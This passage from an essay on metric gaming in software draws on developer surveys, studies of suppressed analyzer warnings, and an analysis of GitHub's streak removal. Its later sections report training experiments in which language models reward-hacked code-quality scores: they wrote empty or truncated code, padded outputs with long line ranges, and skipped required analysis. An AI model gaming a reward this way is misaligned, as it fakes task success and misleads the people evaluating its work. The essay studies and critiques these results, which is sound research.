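Two of its 2024 questions are more relevant to how people respond to a target. Asked how they felt about having their productivity measured, 42% of developers were comfortable, 40% were neutral and 18% were uncomfortable. So most didn't object to measurement, though only a third of those asked a year later thought it was accurate. In the other 2024 question, only 22% said they fully understood how the company used the results in its decisions, and 46% had a limited understanding or none.

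If nearly half of developers don't know what the company does with their figures, many of them have to guess, and by Austin's reasoning the cautious guess is that the figures matter. More openness might therefore reduce gaming of figures that are harmless. It wouldn't reduce gaming of a figure that determines someone's bonus, because the developer would then know for certain that raising it earns them more money.

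JetBrains weighted the answers by country, employment, programming language and use of its products, but acknowledges that its own users may still have been more likely to respond. It also recommends that companies measure how satisfied developers are with their tools, and as a toolmaker it has an interest in their doing so.

### Choosing a metric that is safe to game

Some managers think gaming can be put to good use. LeadDev's *Using cooperative gaming to drive positive engineering change* (2023) argues that gaming a metric isn't always bad, and a group at Microsoft has since built the idea into a measurement system for tens of thousands of developers. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to expect gaming and to choose metrics that people can game only by doing something useful.

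Their example is the time a new employee takes to complete a first pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review and add to the shared code. An organization of about 4,000 developers gamed this metric by giving some new employees a trivial first task, and the time fell by 30%. Those employees completed 23% more pull requests over their first year than a control group. In interviews, they said the code itself hardly mattered, because to submit even a trivial change they had to set up their computers, find their way around the codebase and learn how the team reviews work.

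The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Houck and colleagues measured the benefit by counting pull requests, and they warn in the same paper that more pull requests don't necessarily mean more value. New employees who started with a tiny change may have formed a habit of submitting tiny changes, which would raise the count without extra work. They also don't explain how the organization chose who would get the trivial task.

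An AI tool called FirstMate cut the time to the first pull request by 65%, mostly by automating setup and orientation. If that explanation is right and new employees benefit from doing these tasks themselves, automating them should remove part of the benefit. Houck and colleagues report no first-year figures for people who used FirstMate, so it isn't clear whether those employees learned as much.

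Houck and colleagues argue that when people can improve a metric by doing the right thing, gaming it is "indistinguishable from genuine improvement". They say a company should choose another metric if people can improve it only by doing the wrong thing. But people can improve most code metrics in both ways. For example, a team can lower its technical-debt ratio by repairing code or by suppressing warnings. The ratio passes this test because repairs lower it, but a team in a hurry will pick whichever method takes less time.

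A stricter test would be to ask what the easiest way of improving the metric forces people to do:

| Metric | Easiest way to improve it | Useful work this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first pull request | Submit a trivial change | Setting up tools and learning how reviews work |
| Violations of layout rules | Run an automatic formatter | None by hand, but the layout does become consistent |
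| Test coverage | Write tests that check no results | Getting the code to run inside a test |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | Cut a function in half | Little, unless the halves make sense separately |
| Parameters per method | Pass a map | None, and it makes errors harder to find |
| Technical-debt ratio | Suppress warnings | None |

Layout rules pass this test because a team that runs a formatter only to raise its score still gets the consistent layout the rules require.

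Writing tests to raise a coverage score has some value. Getting neglected code to run in a test can take real effort, because the programmer may have to separate it from a database or a network connection. The resulting test will at least fail if the code crashes, and the next programmer can add proper checks to it. But most of that benefit comes from the first test. A fifth test written only to raise coverage from 79% to 80% adds very little.

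The maintainability metrics mostly fail. Programmers can suppress a warning without understanding it. A team could require a written reason for every suppression to make programmers read the warning first, but they could still write "false alarm" without reading it.

Houck and colleagues also protect against gaming by counting a metric as improved only if the company's measures of speed, ease and quality don't get worse as a result. They provide no dashboards for individuals and say that managers never use the system to rank engineers, though a separate leaderboard at Microsoft has ranked employees by token use. Leaving individuals out should reduce the pressure to game the metrics. Checking the other measures would catch a team that spent weeks splitting functions and delivered nothing else. It probably wouldn't catch a suppressed warning, because suppressing one is quick and does no visible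 harm until the bug behind the warning causes a failure.

Their own main measure of quality is the number of pull requests a team completes per incident, where an incident is a failure in running software. This measure isn't computed from code, but it also fails the stricter test. A team with 20 pull requests and one incident can double its score by splitting every pull request in two. It can also decide not to report a small failure as an incident, as Hoffman's testers did with defects.

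The time an unfamiliar programmer needs to make a change would be a good test of code quality in an experiment. It may also be the best candidate for a maintainability metric that is safe to game, since adding filler or suppressing warnings wouldn't reduce it. Measuring it would take far more work than running a SonarQube scan, because somebody has to make the change and record the hours. A team that chose the task could also still game the metric by picking an easy one.

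## Traces of score-driven changes in code repositories

A code repository stores every version of a program, along with who made each change, when, and usually a short message explaining it. Researchers can search these records for signs of metric gaming in thousands of projects without relying on developers to remember or admit it. But the records rarely show whether a team had a target for a metric, so a change that looks like gaming may have been made for another reason.

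### Silenced warnings

Warning suppressions are the easiest trace to find, because many of them are comments in the code. This invented Python function adds 20% tax to a price and rounds the result to two decimal places:

```python
def price(amount, currency):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
    return round(amount * 1.2, 2)
```

Pylint would normally report that the function never uses the currency. The comment after the # sign stops the report, and the file's score rises as if someone had fixed the problem.

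The comment looks the same whether or not the warning pointed to a real bug. If the rest of the program always supplies a currency, this function has to accept one even if it doesn't need it, so there may be nothing to fix. But there is a bug if the programmer forgot that prices in yen have no decimal places.

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed a random selection of developers at Microsoft. Of the 375 who responded, 46% said they used some mechanism to suppress warnings, including settings files as well as comments. Another 30% didn't use static analyzers at all, so about two thirds of those who did use one probably suppressed some of its warnings. Most of them had an honest reason to do so, since developers' biggest complaint about analyzers was that the wrong checks were on by default, and only 24% would tolerate a tool if a fifth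 of its warnings were false alarms.

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppression comments in the code of 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint, or about one for every 900 lines. Salt alone accounted for 3,200 of them, and 14 projects had none. A project without these comments may still hide warnings, because 26 of the 46 also filtered warnings through settings files, and the study didn't count those filters.

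Over a third of the suppressed warnings concerned conventions such as naming, 6% concerned complexity, and only 39 suppressions concerned security. If developers were suppressing warnings to improve their scores, they were mostly suppressing minor ones.

Hu and colleagues also tracked suppressions over time in ten of the projects. The number generally rose, and in one project, Buildbot, it went from none to 157. But projects tend to gain code as they age, so a rising total doesn't show that developers were suppressing a larger share of their warnings. Sudden jumps usually came from a deliberate clean-up, in which developers fixed some warnings and suppressed the rest. One project gained 55 suppressions in a single commit this way. A team rushing to pass a new quality gate would produce the same kind of jump.

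### Suppressions that hide nothing

The ten projects contained 1,873 suppressions in their latest versions, and 952 (50.8%) hid no warning. In the example above, this would happen if someone later made the function use the currency but left the comment in place. It can also happen when an analyzer changes. Pylint renamed its warning about overly broad error handling, and 99 suppressions still used the old name.

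A suppression comment that hides no warning can't raise the Pylint score. Only about half of the suppressions had any effect, so a manager who counted them all to catch people gaming Pylint would get a number about twice too high. The share of useless suppressions ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but this option is off by default.

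A few suppressions, by contrast, hid more than the people who added them probably intended. A comment at the top of a file can silence one kind of warning throughout the file, including in code added later. In one test file, such a comment on line 15 hid three warnings at first and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings in this way. In 36 of these cases, the extra warnings appeared when someone other than the person who added the suppression edited the file.

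These 59 cases fit the definition of metric gaming, although probably nobody was trying to game anything. They were rare, making up about 4% of the 1,537 suppression histories that Hu and colleagues checked.

### Why developers suppress warnings

Hu and colleagues conclude that false positives, or false alarms, are the most common reason for suppressing a warning, at 34.4%. That figure combines two very different groups. One consists of suppressions in the open-source Python projects. The other comes from 46 Java and JavaScript projects by university students, whose instructors told them to fix every warning that was not "truly unuseful" and justify the ones they left. Recalculating the shares separately gives a different picture:

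| Reason | Python projects (206 warnings) | Student projects (253 warnings) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 31% | 38% |
| Developer accepted the warning but chose not to act | 49% | 9% |
| Analyzer's settings didn't suit the project | 0% | 38% |
| Misleading message | 6% | 8% |
| Problem in someone else's code | 4% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

In the Python projects, developers' own decisions were a more common reason than false positives. Most of these decisions concerned conventions, as when a developer kept a name that broke Pylint's rule because it matched an outside library. The developer seemed to think the fix would take too much work for too little benefit in only 26 of the 206 cases.

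The students had a reason to blame the tool, because "I didn't have time" would not have been an acceptable justification. One analyzer also misread two common JavaScript keywords, which produced 51 false positives, almost a third of the study's total.

The reasons for the Python suppressions are partly guesswork. Hu and colleagues wrote to 35 developers and received 11 replies, which explained 31 suppressions. For the others, the researchers relied on commit messages and discussions or inferred a likely reason from the code.

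Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that used the analyzer FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. Only 239 of these, or 17%, contained a suppression of a specific warning, either in the code or in a filter file (a separate list of warnings to ignore). Two of the researchers then classified a random sample of each type:

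| Reason | Filter files (368 cases) | Comments in code (340 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Correct warning about a problem left unfixed | 27% | 34% |
| Tool's assumption didn't fit the case | 40% | 34% |
| Test code | 7% | 16% |
| Code outside the scope of the analysis | 21% | 11% |

(The suppressions in Java code are technically annotations, which are part of the language, but they do the same job as Pylint's comments.)

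Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues use the term only when the tool misidentified a pattern. If the tool correctly found a pattern that is usually a mistake but was harmless in that case, they classify the reason as a wrong assumption. Many developers would call that a false positive too. Adding the two categories gives 45% for filter files and 38% for comments, both higher than Hu and colleagues' 34.4%.

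The tools also differ. Python lets a running program add parts to an object, so Pylint sometimes has to infer what an object contains and can get it wrong. Java programs declare much more in advance, so FindBugs has less to infer. Pylint also enforces many conventions, which a team can reasonably disagree with even when the tool applies them correctly.

Neither study is clearly better. Liargkovas and colleagues took random samples, and the two researchers who classified them agreed in 84% to 91% of cases before discussing the rest. But they didn't ask any developers why they had suppressed warnings, so this agreement shows only that the two researchers judged the code similarly. Hu and colleagues had some first-hand explanations, but from very few people.

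### What would point to gaming

Suppressions that hide a real problem are the most likely to involve gaming. They make up about 30% of suppressions in Liargkovas and colleagues' classification. Among suppression comments in code, 28% hid something that looked easy to fix. Hu and colleagues' closest category, problems that developers considered not important enough to justify the work of fixing them, covers 13% of the Python cases.

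Even these suppressions may have innocent reasons. A developer may silence a minor warning to keep a more important one visible in a long list, or to postpone a repair until after a release. In five of 23 commits where Hu and colleagues saw developers remove suppressions, the reason was that someone had fixed the underlying problem. Some suppressions also correct for a badly chosen limit. By default, the students' analyzer warned about any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 4, far below the usual limit of 10. A student who silenced the warning for a function that scored 6 was probably not hiding bad code.

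The timing of suppressions would be better evidence. Of 23 commits that added suppressions, 17 did so alongside new code, and in 16 of those the developer added the suppressions in a separate step before merging everything. A developer who silenced a warning after a check rejected the code would leave this sequence, but so would a careful developer who checked their own work before sending it to colleagues.

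To separate the two, researchers would need to know when each project introduced a quality gate. If gaming is common, suppressions of easily fixed problems should rise soon after that date, especially for the rules the gate enforces. Neither study recorded whether its projects had a gate, so they show how widespread the opportunity to game a score is, but not how often people take it. The same caution applies to suppressions that AI agents write.

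### Improvements that the metrics missed

Repositories also contain evidence of the reverse problem, in which developers improve code but the metric doesn't register it. Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (2018), in *Improving Code*, searched more than 300 million commits on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for messages that mentioned one of four qualities. The researchers ended up with 1,282 commits to Java projects in which a developer clearly said that the purpose was to improve one of them:

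- cohesion, or how well the parts of a class belong together
- coupling, or how much classes depend on one another
- complexity
- readability.

They then measured the files before and after each commit, using metrics designed for the quality the commit was meant to improve. A minority of the modified classes improved, ranging from 13% for complexity to 40% for one of the two cohesion metrics. Measured complexity rose slightly overall after commits that were meant to reduce it.

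These percentages probably make the metrics look worse than they are. A developer who simplifies one class may have to adjust a line in several others, and each of those counts as a modified class that failed to improve. Developers may also believe, and say in the commit message, that a change made the code more readable when others would disagree. Pantiuchina and colleagues didn't check how experienced the developers who wrote the messages were.

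The individual cases are more convincing. In one, a developer replaced many bare zeros with a named constant, LEFT_ALIGNMENT, so that a reader could see what the number meant. Neither readability metric changed, because neither accounts for unexplained numbers.

Another developer moved code from an 834-line method that handled many kinds of program statement into 42 new methods, one for each kind. Pantiuchina and colleagues thought the result was clearly easier to work with, but the class's total cyclomatic complexity rose from 25 to 173. Splitting the method should account for only 42 of the 148 added points, one for each new method. The original 25 also looks too low, since a method needs roughly 40 decisions to tell 42 kinds of statement apart. The tool may have undercounted the old version, or the commit may have added new decisions.

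Still, the change was in the direction the formula predicts, and a target for total complexity would have penalized the developer. A complexity limit on each function might not have rewarded the work either, because the original method still needed a long series of "if" statements to choose among the 42 new methods.

The developer's commit message said the change was meant to reduce cyclomatic complexity. Bouwers and colleagues treat that kind of explanation as a sign that someone is only trying to improve the score. But this change made the code better and got a worse score, so the reason given in a commit message isn't a reliable way to detect gaming.

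### Google's search for a measure of technical debt

Google has surveyed its engineers every quarter since 2018 about how much technical debt hinders their work. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023), by two Google researchers, describes an attempt to predict the answers from data the company already had, such as the number of "TODO" notes in the code or the share of it written by people who had since left the team. An automatic measure would have been useful because the survey detects debt only after it has begun to slow people down and produces few answers for each team, perhaps nine or ten from a team of 100.

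The researchers tested 117 metrics for three kinds of debt: code that had deteriorated, teams that lacked expertise, and overdue moves to newer technology. No single metric explained even 1% of the variation in engineers' answers. A statistical model that combined the metrics did better. When it flagged a problem, it was right more than 80% of the time, but it found only 10% to 25% of the problems engineers reported.

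Suppose engineers report problems in 100 places and the model finds 20 of them. A team rewarded for improving the model's output would have no reason to work on the other 80, even if they included the worst problems. This could happen without any gaming, since the team might do excellent work on the 20 it gets credit for.

The researchers suggest that technical debt may be partly invisible in code because it depends on what the code could have been. Writing a program in an old version of Python creates no debt while that version works well and nobody needs to leave it. Once a newer version becomes the standard, the program needs to be converted, even though its code hasn't changed.

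The result doesn't rule out better metrics. Google tested only measures it already collected, for three of the ten kinds of debt its engineers had identified. Individual survey answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the code, which limits how well any metric could predict them. But Google had far more data than most companies, and a company that sets a target for technical debt usually relies on a single analyzer's estimate.

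Google's engineers later reported that technical debt hindered them much less, after the company had introduced training, better planning and tools for managing it. This was the largest shift in five years of the survey. The tools included indicators, such as poor test coverage, that teams could use to track their progress if they already thought they had a problem.

### Rules with little connection to faults

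A metric may have little connection to quality even before anyone makes it a target. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) tested this for MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs, using NXP's software for a small device that let phones receive television. The project didn't enforce any coding standard, so its programmers had no reason to game the rules.

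Boogerd and Moonen followed each rule violation through the project's history to see whether a later fault fix changed that line. Fixes changed 17% of all lines, so a rule was more useful than picking lines at random only if fixes changed more than 17% of the lines that broke it. Of the 72 rules that the project broke at least once, nine were significantly better than chance, and 29 had no violations on lines that a fix changed. Across all rules, only about 6% of violations were on such lines, so a line that broke a rule was less likely than an average line to need a fix.

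Correcting harmless violations can also introduce new faults, as any edit can. Boogerd and Moonen cite an earlier study in which 15% of corrections did so. At that rate, correcting 100 violations would remove about six faults at best and add 15. They conclude that following the whole standard could have made this software less reliable.

That is possible, but the calculation is rough. The 15% figure comes from repairs of faults in other software, and many rule violations need a much simpler edit. The method also misses some of a rule's benefits. It counts a violation as harmless if nobody had found a fault there by the end of the project, and it can miss a fix that adds a new line without changing the old one.

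*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), a follow-up study of a larger NXP television project, found that ten rules significantly predicted where faults would be. But releases with more violations per line didn't have more faults per line. One rule accounted for 83% of all violations. If a manager had asked the team to cut its violations by 80%, it could have done so by working on that rule alone and ignoring any of the ten predictive rules that were harder to follow.

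Most of these rules had no useful correlation with faults, so there was none for Goodhart's law to weaken. Programmers who followed every rule in good faith would have put much of their effort into changes that prevented no faults. A shorter list of rules, chosen because they had predicted faults in the company's own projects, would waste less effort and leave fewer meaningless violations to suppress.

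### When a displayed count disappears

The studies described so far examine code without knowing what pressure the developers were under. On 19 May 2016, GitHub changed that pressure for all users at once by removing two "streak" counters from their profiles without warning. The counters had shown each user's current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the removal.

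Streaks measure activity, not code quality, and GitHub didn't pay anyone for them. But an unannounced change gives much better evidence of cause and effect than an ordinary comparison, because developers didn't choose it and couldn't prepare for it.

Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. Developers from several countries gave up streaks soon after the change, although most who had already passed 200 days carried on at first.

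The clearest hint of padding is the share of days with exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive. In streaks of 60 days or more, this share fell from 36% before the change to 32% after it. Near the end of these streaks, it fell from over 40% to about 36%. This suggests that some people had been contributing just enough to keep the counter going.

The difference is only four percentage points, so most single-contribution days had other causes. A single contribution can also be a substantial piece of work, and Moldon and colleagues didn't examine what the contributions contained. Fewer people kept up long streaks after the change, and those who did may have been more productive to begin with. In that case, the share of single-contribution days could have fallen without anyone changing their habits.

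Weekend work changed even less. Its share of all contributions fell from 21.9% in the year before to 21.8% in the year after, and from 24.3% to 24.0% among developers with streaks of at least 20 days. The estimated drop is much larger in the weeks immediately around the change, between 2 and 10 percentage points, but it shrinks as more weeks are included. Some people probably took more weekends off, at least for a while.

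GitHub left a calendar on each profile that shows the person's activity on each day of the past year. Anyone who wanted to look busy still had a reason to fill it, so removing every display of activity might have had a larger effect. Even so, the study supports Needham's observation that a displayed count can change what programmers do without any formal reward. It also suggests that a company can undo part of the effect by removing the count.

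### Crowding below a limit

Some developers on GitHub had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up when the counters disappeared. But others still reached day 100, and many of those stopped before day 105. The target they had chosen themselves was visible in the data, much as the manager's limit of five defects per module was in Hoffman's account.

A limit on complexity or length could leave a similar mark in code. None of the repository studies described here looked for one, although a static analyzer can easily produce the necessary numbers. In most programs, functions become steadily rarer as complexity increases. A limit could disrupt that pattern by producing more functions than expected at the limit and fewer just above it. For example, a project without a limit might have 160 functions with a cyclomatic complexity of 9, 130 with 10 and 105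 with 11. With a limit of 10, the same project might have 210 functions with a complexity of 10 and only 25 with 11.

A pile of functions just under the complexity limit would come from programmers who removed one or two decisions to get below it. Cutting a function in half usually puts both halves well below the limit, which leaves a gap above the limit without a pile directly under it. So researchers would have to look for both the pile and the gap. They would also have to include functions with suppressed complexity warnings, which remain above the limit.

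Other thresholds are worth checking the same way. The test-coverage condition in SonarQube's default gate starts at 20 new lines, so developers who were avoiding it would produce an unusual number of changes with 19 new lines and few tests. Projects with a technical-debt ratio just under 5% would also be worth examining, especially if their suppressions or excluded files had increased shortly before they earned an A.

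A pile of scores at the limit could have an innocent explanation, such as a common design that happens to score 10. Comparing projects with different limits would help rule this out. If scores pile up at 10 in projects that allow 10, and at 15 in projects that allow 15, the limit is almost certainly the cause. Each project would need to be measured with its own analyzer, because tools count decisions differently.

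Crowding would show that a limit had influenced the code, but the influence might be good. A programmer who simplifies a function until it scores 10 has done what McCabe's limit was meant to encourage. To tell whether the edits had made the code easier to maintain, researchers would have to measure how long programmers new to it take to make changes, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

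## Models trained to maximize quality scores

Researchers who search repositories usually don't know whether a developer was trying to raise a score. With an AI model, they can train it to raise the score, then compare the code it writes before and after training. These experiments use language models, which write programs by generating text, and train them with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely.

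### From warnings to a reward

Training a model on a quality score repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a programming task and writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A static analyzer checks each answer.
3. A formula turns the findings into a number, the reward.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.

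Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same task. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the method makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were. Because it uses only the rewards, it favors a high-scoring answer regardless of why it scored well.

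*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system, REAL, that uses the simplest formula. An answer scores 1 if a program analyzer finds no problems and 0 if it finds any. An empty program, or one made only of comments, has no unsafe database queries or values of the wrong type, so it scores 1.

This formula also favours short programs. If each line has a 5% chance of triggering a warning, a 10-line program has a 60% chance of being clean, and a 40-line program only 13%. An all-or-nothing reward therefore encourages leaving code out, whereas the technical-debt ratio and the Pylint score encourage padding.

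### When the analyzer decides the whole reward

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for quality alone, and it learned to produce empty code or comments. This is reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. They don't report how often it happened, but they give figures for a later comparison.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, in three sizes. Size here means the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They rewarded some copies for the share of tests their programs passed, some for a clean analyzer report, and some for the average of the two. For maintainability, the analyzer was MyPy, which checks whether a Python program declares what type of value each function takes and returns, and whether it uses those values consistently. The table gives the results on 519 test problems for the smallest and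 largest models:

| Model size | Rewarded for | Passes all tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | Nothing (before training) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | MyPy | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion weights | Nothing (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
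| | MyPy | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

When MyPy was the only reward, the smallest model passed MyPy on all but one of the 519 problems, but the number of working programs fell from 102 to 23. The largest model lost only 13 of its 306 working programs. It also wrote programs that both worked and passed MyPy five times as often as before training, so training on MyPy alone did that model much more good than harm.

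The difference may come from how hard it is for each model to satisfy MyPy without gaming it. MyPy's settings required type declarations, and adding them to a working program doesn't change what it does. A capable model can add them reliably, but a weak one may get a clean report more easily by writing less code. This is a guess, because Yao and colleagues don't describe the programs that failed.

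A model could also label every value "Any", which makes MyPy accept any type. That would satisfy the analyzer without helping a reader understand the code, as happened when the developers packed eight parameters into a map. The paper doesn't report how many declarations used "Any".

Rewarding only the tests made the code less secure. One set of 85 tasks involved database queries, where careless code lets an attacker insert their own commands. After the 7-billion-parameter model trained on tests alone, its share of working programs rose from 65% to 87%, but the share without a detected weakness fell from 88% to 6%. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that workers would shift effort away from whatever their employer doesn't measure. This result is the clearest parallel in the experiments on code, although a model, unlike a worker, isn't saving effort.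 With both rewards, 86% of the programs worked and none had a detected weakness.

Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same analyzers that supplied the reward, so a model that had learned to exploit their blind spots would score as high as one that had learned to write better code. The security tasks had separate safety tests, but the researchers used them as a competing training reward, not as an outside check on the results.

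### Asking people to judge the code

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did check their results with human judges. Their analyzer combines Pylint, Radon, MyPy and other tools, and gives each finding a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem. If W is the total weight, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

A program without findings scores 1, and a single low-severity finding, which has a weight of 1, halves that. The full reward also counts whether the program works:

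reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format term only checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code.

How a formula combines quality and correctness determines whether useless code can still pay. The next table compares four ways of scoring the same programs, assuming that a program that does nothing fails every test:

| Program | Analyzer only | Average of tests and analyzer | Robeyns and Aitchison's formula | Both required |
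|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no warnings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, two low-severity warnings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Does nothing, no warnings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 |

Robeyns and Aitchison's formula can score a program that does nothing above a working program with two small flaws. A clean, working program still scores highest, so a model that can write one gains nothing by writing anything else, but a weak model rarely can.

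Requiring both conditions removes the reward for useless code, but a weak model then gets no reward on most tasks, so training has few successes to reinforce. For this reason, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which lowers the reward for programs that pass their tests but trigger serious security findings, gives partial credit.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. For Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion weights, the term raised the average quality score from 0.77 to 0.88 and correctness from 57% to 69%. Llama 3.2, the same size, improved a little in quality and was about as correct as before. OLMo 2, with 1 billion weights, also improved in quality, but its correctness fell from 31% to 22%. As in the REAL experiments, the smallest model lost the most correctness. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without loss of correctness,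 but this is true of only two of the three models.

As a check for reward hacking, human judges compared pairs of programs, one from each version of Qwen 2.5, in random order and without labels. They chose the quality-trained program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the score still reflected at least some of what people value, because people would not prefer an obvious exploit such as an empty file.

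The judges' preference is weaker evidence that the code was easier to maintain. They only had to click on the program that looked better, and type declarations and tidy layout are easy to see. The programs they compared came from the model that had gained the most, not from OLMo 2. Some of the published examples still contain faults that the analyzer should catch. One quality-trained program imports a mathematics library it never uses, and another computes a digital fingerprint of its data but does nothing with the result.

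### Pylint and Ruff as rewards

Other researchers have used ordinary Python analyzers as the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One was the Pylint score divided by ten. The others measured whether the answer contained code, whether the code followed Python's grammar, how closely it resembled a reference solution, and how many tests it passed.

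They then measured how many problems each model solved on five sets of test problems, which gives 20 scores for each reward. Training on the Pylint score alone raised 15 of the 20, and training on tests alone raised 12. For example, the model Dream-Coder solved 70.1% of the problems in one set before this training, 73.8% after training on the Pylint score, and 68.3% after training on tests. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, since one problem in that set is worth 0.6 percentage points.

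The models therefore did not collapse into trivial code, although a two-line program that prints a greeting can score 10 out of 10 in Pylint whatever the task. Three things may explain this. Pylint gives extra weight to errors such as undefined names, so its score partly reflects whether a program can run. The models were also larger than those that deteriorated most in the other experiments. Finally, the training penalized a model for drifting far from a reference copy, which was updated every 64 steps. This would discourage a sudden switch to trivial code, though not a gradual one.

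Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether programs passed tests, not whether people could read or maintain them. Their study therefore shows that a quality score can be a usable reward for training models to write correct programs, but not that the programs' quality improved. It also doesn't report whether models padded their programs, which Pylint's formula would reward. The two models that write from left to right produced longer responses under some rewards, but they were instructed to reason before answering, so the extra text may have been reasoning rather than code.

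The grammar reward did much worse. It gives the maximum score to any program that Python can parse, even a useless one. After training with it, DiffuCoder, a model that fills in a whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right, dropped from 65.2% to 49.4% on the same set of problems. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. But training on tests alone also reduced DiffuCoder's score, to 59.1%, so this model may simply be easily damaged by further training. Every combination of rewards the team tried also left it below its starting score on that set.

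Much smaller models did respond to an analyzer by writing less. Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights using Ruff, another Python analyzer. When Ruff's warnings were the only signal, training could push the models toward shorter answers, which had fewer warnings but didn't reliably solve more problems. A reward that combined Ruff with tests reduced this effect and raised the share of solved problems by up to 13 percentage points.

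Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained models also wrote shorter programs on average, and two of the three were at least as correct as before, so short code isn't necessarily a sign of gaming. Researchers have to test what a short program does to tell whether it is concise or incomplete.

Padding does appear when the reward allows it. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) trained a model to find and repair problems in short scripts. An early version of the reward counted the real problems the model listed but not its wrong entries, so the model learned to list long ranges of line numbers, such as 1 to 1,300, with the same text beside each. It also skipped the written analysis and worked only on the repaired script, because the penalty for a faulty analysis was too small. The researchers found these tricks by reading outputs during training, then changed the reward. Their response resembles Hoffman's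 account of managers who added a rule each time their staff found a new way to lower the defect count.

### How often researchers checked for gaming

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), the broadest survey of this research, reviews 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026 that tried to make AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Kadam found 6,942 separate records in three databases and followed citations to find more. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened the records and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person checked samples and agreed with 80% of the model's decisions about which full papers to include. Kadam could not obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought, so the review may miss some kinds of work.

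Of the 628 studies, 124 trained a model. Of these, 114 measured whether the code still worked, but only 15 measured any quality other than the one the training was meant to improve. For instance, a researcher who trains a model to avoid security weaknesses usually doesn't check whether its code becomes harder to read. About a fifth of the training studies used human evaluation.

These figures don't show exactly how many studies checked their gains independently. Robeyns and Aitchison measured the quality they were targeting, but they used human judges as well as their own analyzer. A study could also measure several qualities with the same tools that supplied its reward. Kadam says the stronger studies require code to pass tests and measure its quality with a different tool from the one used in training, but few studies do both.

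The review says that every family of techniques built on a single automated signal shows some gaming. It supports this with examples but does not count how often models gamed a score. In one study it cites, practically empty output had a maintainability index of 100% and no code smells. The review cites two studies, one of them REAL, for the claim that analyzer-only training leads to short or empty code. Kadam concludes that rewards for quality alone "collapse to degenerate code". This is too strong as a general rule, since the larger REAL models kept most of their working programs and Ouyang and colleagues' Pylint reward often helped.

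Other rewards can push toward longer code. Kadam points out that an AI model acting as judge may rate longer answers higher, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to write more. No study in the review separates this effect from a real gain in readability.

Kadam also ran a training experiment with a better set of outside measures. He trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion and about 26 billion weights, and rewarded code only if it passed the tests and had no analyzer findings. He then compared each trained model with its original. Both had four attempts at every task, and an analyzer helped choose the best attempt.

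Training cut maintainability issues per thousand lines by about a third in both models. The change in cognitive complexity was too small to distinguish from chance. An AI judge rated one model's code 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, but its ratings showed no clear difference for the other model. Human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each program, rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher, well within the margin of error of about 0.26.

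A real but modest improvement could hide inside that margin. Still, the models improved far more on the analyzer's count than on anything the analyzer didn't compute. Nobody had to write empty code for the score to move away from what people noticed. (Kadam's tests of analyzer feedback without training found a similar gap.)

Quality-score training had mixed effects on correctness. On an older set of short problems, the larger model's solve rate fell from 94% to 88%, while the smaller model's rose from 86% to 93%. Neither model's results changed noticeably on programming contests held after the models' original training.

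### What training does without a motive

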